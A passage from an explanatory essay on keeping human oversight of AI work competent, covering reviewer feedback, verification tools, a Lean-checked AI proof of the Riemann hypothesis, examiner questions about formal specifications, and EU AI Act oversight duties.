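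Adaptation also depends on finding out about mistakes. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research across several professions, concludes that people need feedback on their performance to learn where an AI is strong and where it is weak. A manager who approves a faulty analysis and never learns that it was faulty will probably trust the AI more next time. Planted errors and vivas can provide this feedback, so they would be useful even if people do adapt.

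### Will better tools be enough?

Perhaps the manager just needs a better tool. It could link every figure in the email analysis to its source, list the assumptions, and warn that customers who open emails may differ from those who don't. A manager who reads that warning needs much less skill to catch the error than one who has to think of that difference alone.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since several of their own remedies are tools. But a tool's explanation may be wrong, and a convincing explanation can make people trust the AI too much. Reading explanations also takes attention that a tired reviewer lacks. Ahmed and colleagues describe healthcare research in which complex explanations further burdened overloaded clinicians and encouraged mental shortcuts. An employer would still have to give reviewers enough rest and assign the work to people who know the subject.

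Better tools may reduce how much a reviewer has to know without making the reviewer unnecessary. In Gan and Gan's model, an organization that uses the best tool is the most exposed when that tool stops working.

### Will alignment make oversight unnecessary?

If alignment succeeds, meaning that AI systems do what people intend, the case against human review could be very strong. Suppose only one AI analysis in 1,000 contains a serious error, and a reviewer catches half of all errors while wrongly rejecting 5% of sound work. Out of 1,000 analyses, the reviewer will reject about 50 sound ones and have an even chance of catching the faulty one. An employer could reasonably decide that the review is not worth the trouble unless that error would be very damaging.

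Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has shown that alignment can make AI this reliable. Users also want different, sometimes conflicting things, so even a well-aligned agent will sometimes act against a particular user's wishes. And if developers align AI by training it on people's approval, careless approval will train it badly.

The calculation also assumes that the employer knows the error rate. To estimate it for their own work, employers need competent people to check a sample for errors, including those that no automatic test would find. A very reliable assistant would therefore justify fewer reviewers, but they would need to be highly skilled and would get little practice, because they would rarely see a real error.

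### Proofs that nobody has to read

Some work doesn't need a human reviewer who understands all of it. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published the same month, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that the proof was 17 million lines long and that they had certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

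Formal proofs are often much longer than ordinary ones because they spell out steps that mathematicians skip. Mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the "de Bruijn factor", according to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026). Formal proofs of the same theorem can also vary greatly in length. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that computer checks had confirmed both the original proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared five days later. Someone who read one line every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would need almost 23 years to read the original and about five weeks to read the shorter version.

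The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean allows researchers to trust mathematics that an AI produced. Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A person still has to judge whether that statement matches what mathematicians mean by, for example, the Riemann hypothesis. People had already written a formal version of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports.

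A small mistake in such a statement can make the proof worthless. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where a function called zeta equals zero lie on a single line. Zeta is defined by the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … where that sum has a finite value, and mathematicians extend it to other values of s. The function is never zero where the original sum works. If someone forgot the extension and wrote a statement about that region alone, the statement would be true and Lean would accept a proof of it, but the proof would not address the real problem.

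Checking statements is much less work than checking proofs. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, from the technology company noze, describes a release in which anyone checking the translation into Lean has to read 12 statements instead of 249 pages. The release also lists the axioms that each result relies on.

An examiner should therefore ask people who oversee such work about the statement, its assumptions and the check itself. Suppose an AI writes a program that handles refunds, along with a computer-checked proof that no customer ever receives more than they paid. The examiner could ask the person who has to approve it:

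- What useless program would also satisfy this rule? (One that refuses every refund.)
- What does the proof take for granted? (Among other things, that the payment records are correct.)
- What could still go wrong? (The program could pay the wrong customer, as long as that customer had paid at least as much.)
- How do you know that the check covers the program we will actually run? (Someone ran it again on the final version.)

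Someone could answer all of these questions without having read any of the proof. They would still need to understand refunds well enough to notice what the rule leaves out. To test this, the examiner could also remove an important condition from a rule and see whether the candidate notices that it is missing.

Most office work can't be checked like this. A computer can confirm the arithmetic in the email analysis, but not that the two groups of customers are comparable. To state formally that the email raised spending, someone would have to decide how to estimate what customers would have spent without it, which is the same judgment the manager has to make. An examiner still has to ask about the reasoning behind this kind of work.

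### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains three duties that affect how competent overseers must be. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, weakened one and postponed the other two.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Since February 2, 2025, with new wording since July 27, 2026 |
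| 14 | Companies that supply high-risk systems | Design them so that people can oversee them effectively | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| 26 | Organizations that use high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |

The earlier date applies to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as choosing between job applicants. The later one applies to AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules. An assistant that analyzes marketing emails would usually be in neither group, so only Article 4 would apply to the marketing manager's employer.

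Article 4 used to require companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Even then, they did not have to measure what their employees knew, according to the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*. The new wording adds that companies do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The preamble to the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that the stricter duty did not suit every company and was a particular burden on small ones.

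The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must enable its overseers, as far as appropriate, to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions for policing and border control.

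The system must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard this requirement is to enforce and argues that the Act pays too little attention to design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Awareness is also a modest goal, since training has not prevented the bias.

Article 26 goes further by requiring that overseers have authority as well as competence and training, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It also requires "necessary support", which could reasonably include time, although the article does not mention it. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how people should stay competent when AI does the routine work. The Act does not require an oral examination either, but an employer could use viva results as part of its evidence that overseers are competent. It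 would need other evidence that they have the authority to intervene. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on both articles, which may clarify what it expects.

These duties may not apply to many existing systems for years. If a high-risk system is already in use when the rules start to apply, the rules will cover it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

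The Omnibus does allow officials to question people aloud in one situation, when the EU's AI Office inspects a company. The officials may ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers. This power covers only the systems that the Office supervises, which include many whose supplier also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The officials would be investigating whether the company had broken the rules, but an employee who could not explain the system would probably weaken the company's case.
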